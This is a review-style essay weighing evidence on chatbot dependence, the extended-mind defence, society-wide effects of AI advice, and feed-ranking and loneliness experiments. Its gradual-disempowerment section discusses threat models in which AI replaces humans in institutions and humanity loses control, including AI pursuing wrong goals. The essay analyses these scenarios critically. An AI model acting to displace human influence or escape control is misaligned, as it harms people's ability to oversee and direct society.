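The signs of problematic chatbot use are losing control of the habit, letting it crowd out other priorities, or carrying on despite conflict and real harm. Liking a chatbot, confiding in it or thinking of it as human does not meet this standard, and relying on it for reassurance is not in itself a disorder.

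The 12 original studies in the review, two of them preprints, show that people form bonds that matter to them, but don't establish attachment in the full sense or a distinct behavioural addiction. Impram and colleagues complain that researchers blur these ideas together and treat robots, scripted chatbots and systems built on language models as one thing. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, another review, covers a paper that blurs attachment with addiction by defining addiction to generative AI as an excessive attachment that is difficult to stop.

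The Impram review also has weaknesses. It interprets studies rather than combining their results statistically, and it does not claim to be exhaustive. The records of the original database search no longer existed, so the team rechecked each source, dropping two and adding one they had overlooked.

The main difficulty with the argument is that failing to show addiction does not show that there is none, especially when few researchers have measured the right things. Some of what users report resembles clinical addiction. Users described grief, anger and distress when Replika removed erotic role-play. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compares this reaction to withdrawal, while allowing that it may not be clinically diagnosable. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports that some users also grieve when an update changes a companion's personality. PsyPost's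 *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction* describes a set of 334 Reddit posts and comments in which users wrote about chatbots dominating their thoughts and about failed attempts to quit.

Distress at separation is only one of the four signs of attachment, though, and people who grieve for a dog are not said to be in withdrawal. The Reddit posts are closer to the criteria for addiction, but people who post about a chatbot habit are unlikely to be typical users, so the posts cannot show how common the problem is. A man who cannot cut down his evenings with a companion chatbot, and has stopped seeing his friends because of them, is emotionally dependent and harmed by it, whether or not a psychologist would call him attached or addicted.

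### Thinking with tools

In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined two people on their way to a museum in New York. Inga remembers the address, while Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks it up in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so it is part of his mind. Their conditions were that Otto always has the notebook with him, finds things in it easily, trusts the entries without a second thought, and accepted each of them when he wrote it down. On this account, it would be a mistake to assess Otto's thinking without the notebook.

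Clark extended the idea to chatbots in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025). He recalls the worry in Plato's *Phaedrus* that writing would make people forgetful, and argues that humans by nature build thinking systems out of brains and tools. People can gain from this even when the tool outperforms them. In the board game Go, human players began making more original moves after programs had surpassed them.

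Satellite navigation is an everyday example of delegated judgment. A driver who follows it can do without a skill she seldom needs, just as sailors no longer steer by the stars, and she can watch the traffic instead of a map.

But relying on satellite navigation may weaken a driver's ability to find her own way. Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot (2020) tested the spatial memory of 50 regular drivers and retested 13 of them three years later. Those who had used satellite navigation more between the tests showed a steeper decline. Heavier users did not seem to have started using it because they thought they had a poor sense of direction, which is evidence against reverse causation, but 13 people is a very small sample. A defender can accept the result and still argue that the driver is better off as long as she has her phone.

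That reply works less well for a chatbot. Otto wrote his notebook himself, whereas an assistant produces claims that its user has never considered, and the company behind it can change its answers overnight. Errors are also harder to notice. A driver whose navigation fails finds out when she reaches the wrong street, but someone who takes bad advice about a quarrel with her brother may never find out. Clark accepts part of this and wants people to get better at judging when to trust what an AI produces. His defence therefore depends on a skill that people may not practise if the answers are usually good.

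### If a long trial found lasting harm

If researchers randomly assigned several thousand people to keep or give up one of these products for two years, and those who kept it ended up worse off, one of the four arguments, reverse causation, could not explain the result.

The argument from small averages would fail only if the average harm were large. If the harm were small but real, defenders would be right about its size, but they could no longer dismiss it as noise or easily maintain that the product mostly serves its users. The objection to loose language would still hold, since a product can leave people worse off without addicting them. The extended-mind defence would still hold if people became worse at working without the tool, because its defenders already accept that loss. It would fail for a particular product if people were worse off even while using it.

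## The view that small effects on individuals add up to a change in society

Even if a long trial found that a product left each user slightly better off, their society could still lose something. People who hold this view worry about what happens when millions of people take the same advice, when one model settles what a disputed word means, and when institutions no longer need people's work.

### The same advice to a million people

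*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of the ways AI could harm whole societies, gives the example of a chatbot that persuades one person to spend a lunch break in Central Park. That person has a relaxing walk, but if a million copies of the chatbot persuade a million people to go at once, the park is overcrowded. Critch and Russell argue that AI systems need "scope sensitivity", meaning they should act differently, and usually more cautiously, depending on how many copies are running and where.

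A trial of a thousand people before launch would show that the chatbot's advice to eat lunch in the park worked for those thousand. A trial after launch might show that people who followed the advice had a worse lunch break than people who stayed at their desks. But it would not measure how the crowd also spoils lunch for people who had eaten in the park for years without any chatbot.

Critch and Russell's other example is a fictional chatbot that helps people talk about stress. During a six-month test, users say that it helps them a great deal, and they almost never regret using it. After its release, more than half of people aged 20 to 30 become regular users, and it often advises them to "get some distance from their stressors". Someone who heard this alone might think about leaving college and then drop the idea, but because their friends are hearing it too, leaving seems more acceptable,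 and whole groups of friends quit their jobs or courses together. The test missed the danger because it did not recruit groups of friends. An ordinary randomised trial could also miss it, because a student without the chatbot might leave college when friends who use it leave, making the two groups look alike.

Shared advice also changes how mistakes are distributed. Suppose a thousand people each ask a different adviser whether to take their savings out of the same bank, and each adviser has a 5% chance of being wrong. About 50 people will get bad advice. If they all ask one model, which also has a 5% chance of being wrong and gives everyone the same answer, usually nobody gets bad advice, but one time in twenty everybody does. Each person's risk is 5% in both cases, but a bank that can survive 50 needless withdrawals might not survive a thousand.

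These are illustrations, not data. The nearest real event in *TASRA* is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. People later reversed the damage. The crash shows that automated systems can do harm together, but it involved programs trading with each other, so it doesn't show that chatbot advice causes such harm.

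Identical advice can also be good for everyone, such as telling a million people to test their smoke alarms. It becomes harmful when people compete for the same space or jobs, when they copy one another, or when the advice is wrong. A company that runs its assistant centrally could avoid some of this harm by suggesting different parks to different users. That would be harder for the fictional stress chatbot, which people can download and run offline, because no copy would have data on how many others there were.

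### One meaning for a disputed word

Millions of people can also receive the same definition. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, use the term "ambiguity collapse" for what happens when someone asks a language model to apply a word with several legitimate meanings. The model picks one meaning and answers, and people never have the discussion they might have had about the word. This happens with words that have several distinct senses, such as "harmful", which could mean physical, emotional or reputational harm, and with words that have fuzzy boundaries, such as "tall".

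In 2023 an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to check its library catalogue for books depicting "sex acts", after a new law prohibited such books. The Bible is a borderline case because some passages allude to sex acts. A yes or no from the model hides the need for judgment in such cases.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues sort the possible losses by whether they affect the process of deciding, the answer itself or the language people share. As an example of a loss in process, take a manager who asks an assistant which of forty applicants is the most "qualified". She can skip working out whether the job most needs productivity, leadership or someone who gets on with the team, and over the years she may get worse at that kind of thinking.

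The answer may also mislead her, because it confidently presents one ranking and omits those that a different reading of "qualified" would have produced. The ranking may rest on qualities she would not have valued, and she may mistake it for an objective assessment.

Shared language suffers only when many people do the same thing. If thousands of companies rely on one model, its interpretation of "qualified" may become the normal one, and an applicant who does badly under it may do badly everywhere. Vagueness can also help people cooperate. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite the slogan "we are the 99%", which allowed people angry about debt, housing and wages to protest together. With a precise definition, they might have found that they wanted different things.

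People and institutions settle meanings all the time, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that it is worse when a model does. A model is cheap and always available, so its tendencies affect far more decisions than one person's do. Users also tend to treat its reply as final, when they might have argued with a colleague. And institutions usually give reasons that others can challenge. The American judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping", because an insurance dispute depended on the answer. Unlike a model, a judge who answers that question has to justify the answer in public, and another court can overrule it.

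It is less clear that models settle what words mean in the same way for everybody. ChatGPT said the trampoline was landscaping in response to some prompts and said it wasn't in response to others. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also describe a study by He and colleagues in which a panel of models applied Anthropic's written principles to the same scenarios and disagreed in 85% of them about what counted as humanity's benefit. But they also cite Wright's finding that models offer only a few generic descriptions of "democracy" and "free speech", so that rarer but reasonable ones almost disappear.

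Gur-Arieh and colleagues also see a problem when models disagree, because two people may use the word "equality" without realising that their assistants have given them different ideas of it. Agreement and disagreement between models could each do harm, but researchers who count both as harmful need to say beforehand what a harmless result would look like. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that a model often has to choose one meaning to be useful, and that many such choices do no damage. Their work is conceptual and does not measure how often the damage occurs.

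### Institutions that need people less

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) present the most ambitious version of this view in *Gradual Disempowerment*, arguing that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. Kulveit (2025) summarises the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*. Society serves people mostly because they are useful to it, he argues, so we should expect it to serve them less when human thinking stops being useful.

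The argument starts with the claim that institutions have treated people fairly well partly because they needed them. Wages account for about 60% of US economic output and consumer spending for about 70%, so companies have to attract workers and please customers. States need people to pay taxes, obey laws without constant coercion, and serve as soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. Ideas and customs survive only if people pay attention to them and pass them on, and a custom that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with them. People also influence institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting, but Kulveit and colleagues think being needed may matter more.

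The main precedent cited for this view is the "rentier state", which is funded by oil or similar income and depends less on taxing its citizens. Such states can be less responsive to their citizens because they can buy the loyalty of elites and the army. The precedent is suggestive, but Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy. It already had strong democratic institutions when the money arrived, so good institutions may last even after the state depends less on its citizens, though that dependence helped to create them.

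The next step in the argument is that AI replaces people in most of these roles. Companies that insist on human decisions will lose business to faster and cheaper competitors, and states will face similar pressure from their rivals. AI will also replace people in private life, since an AI companion can offer more patience and affection than most people find elsewhere. This step fails if people keep enough work that AI cannot do or that customers want a person to do. Labour's share of US output has stayed near 60% for over a century, through many waves of automation. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left the harder ones to people, but AI may be able to do those as well.

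Even if AI replaces most workers, people might keep their influence through what they own. Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that wages would disappear but income from capital would flow to the humans who own it, and that governments could impose a tax of more than 50% on any income AI systems earned. Kulveit replied in the comments that property rights and taxes both depend on the state, so people would rely on it more than before. Davidson objected that they already rely on it completely. A further reply, posted on Kulveit's behalf, was that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a wage, while a pensioner who loses his pension may starve.

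That answers Davidson's objection about dependence, but it does not show that anyone would take the pension away. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, acknowledged this gap in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin for the *80,000 Hours* podcast. He had no "slam-dunk story" for why humans would ever stop collecting a small share of the wealth, though he thought they would be very vulnerable.

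Culture could in principle protect people even if they earned little. Davidson expects people to remain the main audience for culture, and to copy those who visibly flourish rather than those harmed by addictive products. Kulveit answered that culture shapes what its audience wants. He gave the example of anonymous X accounts that he says influence what Elon Musk thinks, though their owners have almost no money. Davidson replied that people would own the AI systems that produce culture. But an owner may care only about what sells, as the publishers of clickbait already do.

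Another hope is that a healthy institution could correct a failing one, for instance if the state taxed AI companies and gave the money to citizens. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would only move the problem from the economy to politics, because citizens who live on state payments have lost the leverage that taxpayers had, and companies can spend their profits on lobbying against the tax.

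### Whether everyone would lose, and whether they would let it happen

The last step of the argument is that humanity as a whole loses control, perhaps permanently. Davidson finds this step the least convincing. He can see most people losing power, but not the few dozen who run the leading states and AI companies, because they would have strong reasons to cooperate and, if their AI systems were truthful, plenty of warning. He guesses that everyone losing control even though AI systems do what they are meant to do is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. Most people would still lose out in the scenarios he considers more likely.

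Kulveit replied that leaders often serve their institutions more than they direct them, and gave the example of the British monarch, who has little say in what the government does in the monarch's name. Another commenter objected that the monarchy's loss of power had been obvious at the time. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later kings gave way partly because they had seen what happened to those who resisted. The commenter argued that people would also notice if AI systems took power in the same way.

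In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) similarly argues that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the danger worse, and show a society sliding towards disaster "without meaningful opposition". Real societies have conflicts and protest movements, and people respond to what they expect to happen as well as to what has happened. The warning from Kulveit and colleagues has reached a wide audience, for example through CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* (2026).

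Jedlička's criticism is partly unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance. They expect AI surveillance to make protest harder, and Duvenaud told Wiblin that governments might restrict civil liberties because millions of unemployed people would have time to protest. But they say much less about how resistance might succeed. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, points out that people will keep the vote and could use it to ban AI from critical sectors or to require licences. Duvenaud expects competition between countries to prevent any elected party from keeping a promise to do so. That is a forecast, and governments have sometimes agreed to limit dangerous technologies while competing with one another.

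### Evidence that would bear on the view

This view could be true even without bad design or a measurable loss to the average user. If every company stopped trying to hold people's attention, an assistant could still overcrowd a park by giving many people the same sensible advice to go there. Institutions might also be growing less dependent on the average user, even if a perfect study found that this user had lost nothing. The view is therefore compatible with most of the evidence for small average effects, and evidence that companies design products to be hard to leave does little to support it.

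To test this view, researchers would have to compare groups. They could give an assistant to everyone in some randomly chosen colleges and to nobody in others, then count how many students dropped out, including those who never used it. They could ask hiring managers what "qualified" means before and after their companies adopt the same model, and see whether the range of answers narrows. Sharma and colleagues could not have detected such changes, because they examined each conversation separately.

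For the larger argument, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of economic output, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, the share of popular culture made by people, and how many people have close relationships with AI systems. These figures would measure how far AI had replaced people, but not whether institutions were serving people worse. Researchers would also need to check whether governments that came to rely less on wage taxes became less responsive to voters. The central claim would look much weaker if wages fell sharply as a share of national income in several democracies but policy still followed public opinion as closely as before.

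Such a test could take decades. Davidson thinks a slow process leaves time to study the problem and respond as it develops. Kulveit and colleagues fear that by the time the evidence is clear, voters and governments will have lost much of their ability to act on it.

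## Do recommendation feeds take attention that people would rather keep?

Feeds have been around longer than companion chatbots or AI assistants, and researchers have tested them in large experiments on real users. A feed's ranking takes attention that people would rather keep if it causes some use that they don't want. Time on feeds might also weaken people's ability to concentrate on other things, even if they want to spend that time there. There is good evidence that ranking can raise use, and reasonable evidence that a substantial part of social media use is unwanted. The evidence on concentration is thinner, and very little of it concerns ranking.

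### Does ranking raise use?

The obvious comparison is with a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from the accounts a user follows. In 2023 X let its users choose between this feed and a ranked one, which was the default. That summer, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned active American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. 4,965 people finished the study (*The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, 2026).

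Before the experiment, about three-quarters of these people used the ranked feed and a quarter used the chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues could therefore test the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off in the same experiment.

Switching the algorithm on raised engagement by an effect size of 0.14. At the end, 82% of the people who had switched to it said they were using X no less than before, compared with 77% of those who had stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off lowered engagement by 0.06, a drop that chance could explain. Neither change had a measurable effect on wellbeing. The researchers worked without X's help, so they measured engagement from users' own reports, which are a rough guide to time spent.

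Switching the algorithm on also changed people's politics slightly. They became more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and to regard the criminal investigations into Donald Trump as unacceptable. Switching it off did not move people back. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because the ranked feed had led people to follow new accounts, especially those of conservative activists. A chronological feed shows posts from every account a user follows, including those the algorithm introduced. By the end of the study, the chronological feeds of people who had tried the ranked feed contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had not.

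If this explanation is right, experiments that switch an algorithm off will underestimate its effect, because the "off" feed still reflects years of its suggestions. But the people who switched the algorithm on were a different group from those who switched it off. People who take the trouble to choose a chronological feed may want more control than most users and may react differently to losing it. The researchers adjusted for age, education and similar traits but could not adjust for personality.

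The difference between switching the algorithm on and switching it off is also less clear for engagement than for politics. The data are compatible with an increase of 0.03 to 0.25 when it was switched on, and with anything from a fall of 0.12 to a rise of 0.01 when it was switched off, so the two effects could be the same size. Everyone in the experiment was already a regular user of X, so it cannot show what happens to people who have just joined, as the sociologist Celia Díaz Catalán points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026).

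Ranked feeds can keep people on a platform for longer than chronological ones. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that moved some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed during the 2020 US election, with Meta's cooperation. Those users spent substantially less time on the platforms, but their political knowledge and their feelings about the other party did not change significantly over three months. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that randomised tests inside Twitter also found people spent longer on a ranked feed. All of these results are several years old, and the companies have since changed their ranking systems.

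The extra time is not necessarily a loss, because a chronological feed can be a poor product. Someone who follows forty accounts may find nothing new after five minutes, or may have to scroll past thirty posts from a talkative acquaintance to reach one from a close friend. A ranking that fixes these problems will increase use by making the feed better.

### Other ways of ranking

A feed can also rank posts by something other than predicted engagement. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five such rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit for six months around the 2024 US election. Participants installed a browser extension that sent the posts they were about to see to the researchers' server, which reordered the posts and sent them back. The sample was 9,386 people who kept the extension for at least a week, including a randomly chosen group who continued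 to see the platforms' own rankings.

The main aim was to reduce affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than the other one. The table shows each ranking's effects on affective polarization and time spent. A dagger marks results that would arise by chance less than 5% of the time if the ranking had no effect.

| What the new ranking did | Polarization (effect size) | Facebook (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) | Reddit (minutes a day) |
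|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved up compassionate, curious or well-reasoned posts | −0.015 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Did the same and moved down insults and outrage | −0.042† | −0.37† | +0.48† | −0.22† |
| Replaced political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.46† | +0.36† | −0.14 |
| Replaced posts on political and social issues with ones likely to appeal to both parties | −0.011 | +0.06 | −0.51† | +0.01 |
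| Added news from credible outlets | −0.044† | −0.38† | +0.19 | −0.04 |

Taken together, the five rankings reduced polarization very slightly, by 0.027. The average gap between people's warmth ratings of the two parties, on a 100-point scale, shrank by about 1.5 points from around 40.

Stray and colleagues report overall changes in time spent of −0.37 minutes a day on Facebook, −0.20 on Reddit and +0.32 on X. The sample averaged about five and a half minutes a day on Facebook and three on X, so people spent roughly 7% less time on Facebook and 11% more on X. The overall figure for X needs some care because it is almost identical to the result for the first two rankings alone, while a plain average of all five would be about +0.13. The ranking designed to appeal to both parties cut time on X by half a minute a day.

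On Facebook, four of the five alternatives held people for less time, as one would expect if the company had tuned its feed to hold them. On X, three or four of the alternatives seem to have held people longer, which fits less well with the view that platforms have already found the ranking that keeps people longest. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team says in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that it does not know why the platforms differ.

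The new rankings had no detectable effect on wellbeing. The estimate was −0.003, precise enough to make an average effect of more than about 0.04 in either direction unlikely. People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly when the ranking added news or posts that defied stereotypes. A feed can therefore slightly improve relations between the parties while being slightly less pleasant to read.

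These effects may be small because the extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people do most of their scrolling on phones. A participant who found the new Facebook feed dull could switch to the old one on a phone, and the researchers would have recorded only the drop in desktop time. Many participants also dropped out, and only 3,739 answered the final survey.

### Telling unwanted use from enjoyment

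To measure unwanted use, researchers need to separate it from use that people simply enjoy. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) does this by splitting addiction into two parts. One is habit formation, which means that using something today makes a person want it more tomorrow. The other is a self-control problem, which means that people use more today than they would have chosen in advance.

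A habit alone is not a problem. Someone who plays the piano every evening may find it easier to play the next evening, and be glad of it. A self-control problem with a feed means spending more time on it than planned. A nurse who decides at breakfast to spend half an hour on Instagram that night, but spends an hour and a half, has lost an hour by her own standard, even if each video made her laugh.

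In 2020 Allcott and colleagues recruited about 2,000 American adults and had them install an app that recorded their phone use. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They then tested two changes, each on a randomly chosen part of the sample.

The first change was to pay people, for three weeks, $2.50 for every hour by which they cut their daily use. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39%, which shows only that people respond to money. After the payments stopped, they still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the control group over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less over the three weeks after that. If they had simply enjoyed the apps and formed no habit, they should have gone straight back to their old level.

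The second change gave people a tool for setting daily limits on each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and in most cases people could not override it immediately. Such a tool is useful only to people with a self-control problem, because all it can do is stop them from doing something they will want to do. Nobody paid people to use it, but 78% of those offered it set limits that constrained them, and kept them until the final weeks of the study. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 for three more weeks with the tool.

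The 22 minutes are the more direct estimate of unwanted use. Allcott and colleagues' better-known figure, 48 minutes a day or 31% of all use of the six apps, comes from a model that adds the effect of habit, because unwanted use today also leads to more use later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every extra minute now adds half a minute in the next few weeks, a quarter of a minute in the weeks after that, and so on. An initial 22 unwanted minutes would then grow to 44 once the habit had built up fully. The real model is more complicated, and its result depends on assumptions about how quickly habits fade and how strongly people respond to the cost of using an app.

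People differ widely from the average. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment, estimate that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. These estimates fit the argument that a modest average can conceal a heavily affected minority, but most participants used the apps at least somewhat more than they would have chosen to.

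Defenders of social media can also find support in the brief. About 42% of participants did not want to change their phone use. Allcott and colleagues put the cost of overuse at $4.62 per person every three weeks, or about $20 billion a year across American social media users. Estimates of what those users gain from a single platform range from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year. Some of that apparent gain may come from users not wanting to be the only one of their friends to leave. Even so, people can overuse something and still be better off with it.

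The estimate of unwanted use may be too high, because the surveys walked people through setting limits that matched the amount of use they considered ideal. A tool that people had to find in a settings menu would probably have had less effect. But the estimate may also be too low. It rose when the sample was adjusted to look more like the American population, and the experiment took place before short videos had spread to nearly every platform. The European Commission has since issued a preliminary finding against TikTok's addictive design. The participants were all adults, so the study provides no direct evidence about teenagers.

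A more basic objection is that the method always treats people's plans as a better guide to what they want than their scrolling. Someone may set a strict limit on Sunday because she feels she ought to read more, then discover on Wednesday that she needed an hour of silly videos after a bad shift. Her judgment on Sunday was not obviously better. But if she is still willing to keep the limit after twelve weeks and many such Wednesdays, it is more likely that she meant it.

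The estimate also covers everything in each app, including messages from friends, notifications and endless scrolling, as well as web browsers, which people use to check train times as well as to read Reddit. It therefore does not show how much of the unwanted use comes from ranking. Allcott and colleagues suggest calling a feature engaging if it makes people want to allow themselves more of the product in future, and addictive if people choosing in advance would rather not have it, even though they use it when it is there. Both kinds of feature increase the time people spend, so only the advance choice can tell them apart. Participants in the X experiment did not face quite that choice, but a quarter of them had already switched away from the default ranked feed. This is weak evidence that some people would rather do without it, since most users may never have thought about the setting.

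### What a feed shows and what its users want

Researchers can also study unwanted use by asking people about individual posts. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each of them, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts they followed. The users then went through all the tweets in random order and said how each one made them feel, whether it was political, and whether they wanted to see more like it.

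Comparing the two feeds would not by itself show whether the ranking serves users, so it matters to ask them. Suppose the ranked feed contains more angry tweets than the chronological one. The algorithm may be exploiting the fact that people find it hard to look away from a quarrel, or users may like the angrier tweets from the accounts they follow and be pleased that the algorithm finds them.

The ranked feed contained more anger (effect size 0.47), sadness and anxiety. Its political tweets were more partisan and more hostile to the other side, and they made readers feel worse about their political opponents. Yet readers did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm picked. This supports the idea that it was exploiting reflexive reactions, at least to political tweets. The same pattern appears in the study of 715 X users that compared people's basic values with the posts in their feeds.

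Readers of the ranked feed reported more of every emotion the researchers asked about, including happiness. Milli and colleagues had expected the feed to leave readers happier and less angry, reasoning that companies want users to come back. The finding about preferences concerns political tweets, so it does not show that people disliked the jokes, football and holiday photos in the rest of the feed.

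Milli and colleagues also built each person a third feed from the tweets that person said they most wanted to see. This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than the one Twitter's algorithm produced, but it may also have contained more posts that agreed with the user's opinions. A feed that gave people what they asked for might therefore please them more while showing them less of what their opponents think.

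What people say they want is also an imperfect guide. Someone may say in a survey that she wants more science reporting because she would like to be someone who reads it, and then scroll past it every evening. The study compared posts rather than following people over time, so it cannot show how many minutes they lost to tweets they did not want. If a user glanced at three unwelcome political tweets and moved on, the feed served her badly but took little of her attention.

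### Does it weaken the ability to concentrate?

In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, people paid to cut down also scored 0.09 higher on an index of wellbeing, mostly because they said they could concentrate better and were less easily distracted. Their happiness, anxiety and depression did not change significantly. But they knew they had cut down, and most had probably heard that phones are bad for concentration, so they may have reported what they expected.

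A test of attention is harder to influence in this way. Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025) used one in *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*. Participants watched pictures fade slowly into one another and had to press a key for every picture except those of a rare kind. People whose minds wander tend to press the key for the rare pictures too.

Hersko, in *Two-week smartphone internet block unlocks health benefits, study finds*, describes a month-long trial in which 467 participants agreed to install an app that would block all internet access on their phones for two weeks, over Wi-Fi and mobile data. One group began the block later than the other, so that the researchers could compare people whose phones were blocked from the internet with people who still had access.

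Castelo and colleagues report that in the group that went first, average daily screen time fell from 314 minutes to 161 during the block and rose to 265 afterwards. Sustained attention improved by about as much as it declines over ten years of ageing, or about a quarter of the difference between healthy adults and adults with ADHD. Scores on a test like this may change slowly with age, in which case ten years of decline would be small. The comparison with ADHD is easier to interpret and suggests a real but moderate improvement.

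Castelo and colleagues also report that symptoms of depression fell by an effect size of 0.56, which they describe as larger than the usual effect of antidepressants. This comparison is less convincing, because their measure, dz, divides the average change by the spread of people's changes rather than the spread of their scores. When scores before and after are strongly correlated, dz is larger than ordinary d. For example, if scores typically lie 10 points from the average, the correlation between before and after is 0.8 and the average improvement is 3 points, d is 0.3 but dz is about 0.47. Drug trials also usually compare the medicine with a placebo, whereas people whose internet is blocked know that it is.

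McCombs School of Business' *To Be Happier, Take a Vacation … From Your Smartphone* reports that 57% of participants installed the app and just one in four kept the block on for the whole two weeks. Healio's *Blocking internet on mobile devices improves well-being, mental health* (2025) reports that people who complied only partly still improved, though by less. This difference is only a correlation and doesn't show that a longer block does more good, because the researchers randomized who would start the block first but not who would stick to it. A person with a quiet fortnight at work, for example, may find it easier both to stay offline and to concentrate.

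The larger problem is that the block removed nearly everything people do online with a phone, including work email, news sites and shopping as well as feeds. Participants could still open a feed on a laptop. They also spent more time with other people in person, which might have improved their mood by itself. The trial is good evidence that constant access to the internet harms attention, but it does not show how much of that harm comes from feeds, and it cannot show that a ranked feed is worse than a chronological one.

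It is also unclear whether people's ability to concentrate improved or only their circumstances did. A man who does better on an attention test after two weeks offline may have recovered an ability that years of scrolling had weakened. Or he may do better because no message has arrived in the past hour and he isn't wondering about one. If the second explanation is right, he would lose the benefit when he switched his phone back on, but he would not have suffered lasting damage.

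People blame short videos for poor concentration more often than any other kind of feed, and much of the evidence comes from surveys that compare heavy viewers with light ones. These comparisons show only a correlation, and poor concentration may lead people to watch short videos. For example, a teenager who has always struggled to sit through a film may prefer fifteen-second clips. Poor sleep could also explain the link, since people who sleep badly concentrate less well the next day and may spend the night watching videos. A meta-analysis, which averages the results of many studies, can measure the correlation more precisely but cannot by itself show what causes it.

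### The trial that nobody has run

None of these experiments changed only the ranking and then measured attention over several months. Gauthier and colleagues came close to changing only the ranking, but the ranked feed also adds posts from strangers, and they measured political opinions and wellbeing, not attention. Stray and colleagues ran a long enough study, but they did not test attention, and three of their rankings changed which posts people saw as well as the order. Castelo and colleagues tested attention, but they blocked all mobile internet access, and only for two weeks.

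A platform could fill this gap fairly easily. On both phones and computers, it could randomly assign users to either its usual ranking or a ranking of the same posts by how much each user says they want to see them. Everything else, including notifications and autoplay, would stay the same. Users would take a test of sustained attention at the start and again after one, three and six months. At the end, the researchers would ask each user which ranking they wanted for the next month and make that choice binding, so that users chose in advance rather than while scrolling.

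The trial would need about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect on attention of 0.05 standard deviations. Stray and colleagues spent more than $400,000 on recruitment and began with 2,729 people in their control group and about 1,400 on each of the new rankings. A company with hundreds of millions of users could run the larger trial on a tiny fraction of them.

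Suppose the usual ranking raised use by ten minutes a day. If most people chose to keep that ranking and their attention was no worse after six months, the extra time would look like a service they wanted. If most people chose to give up the ranking, it would be taking time they would rather have kept, even if their attention was unharmed. If their attention declined a little more at each test, that would be the first direct evidence that ranking itself causes the cumulative damage that critics of feeds describe.

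## Do companion chatbots create emotional dependence, or attract people who are already lonely?

Researchers have followed chatbot users for between fifteen minutes and a year. People tend to feel less lonely right after a conversation. Trials lasting a few weeks have found little average effect on loneliness, and year-long surveys link continued use to slightly lower well-being. Reasonable evidence supports the idea that loneliness leads people to chatbots, but whether chatbots make people lonelier or emotionally dependent is much less certain.

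### Relief after a conversation

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned people to spend 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to another person, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Another group talked to a chatbot that the researchers had described as a person. Everyone rated their loneliness before and after on a 100-point scale.

| Activity | People | Loneliness before | Change |
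|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | −6.8 |
| Talking to a chatbot they believed was a person | 32 | 42.7 | −9.9 |
| Talking to a person | 46 | 38.4 | −7.1 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | −3.1 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | +4.9 |

The chatbot (effect size 0.25) and the person (0.24) gave almost the same relief. But the person was a stranger, another paid participant, so the result does not show that a chatbot is as comforting as a friend. The chatbot also seemed to help more than YouTube, though 37 viewers are too few to say much about a gap of less than four points. The largest fall was among people who believed the chatbot was human, but they were not a representative group, because the researchers excluded the 63% who had seen through the deception.

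De Freitas and colleagues excluded about half of their 601 recruits for misunderstanding a question about the survey. The results held when they included those people.

In a second experiment, 314 people spent 15 minutes a day for a week talking to a chatbot that remembered their earlier conversations, while 362 others only rated their loneliness each day. The average session lowered loneliness from 36.6 to 30.7 (an effect size of 0.20). The drop was largest on the first day and about the same in each later session.

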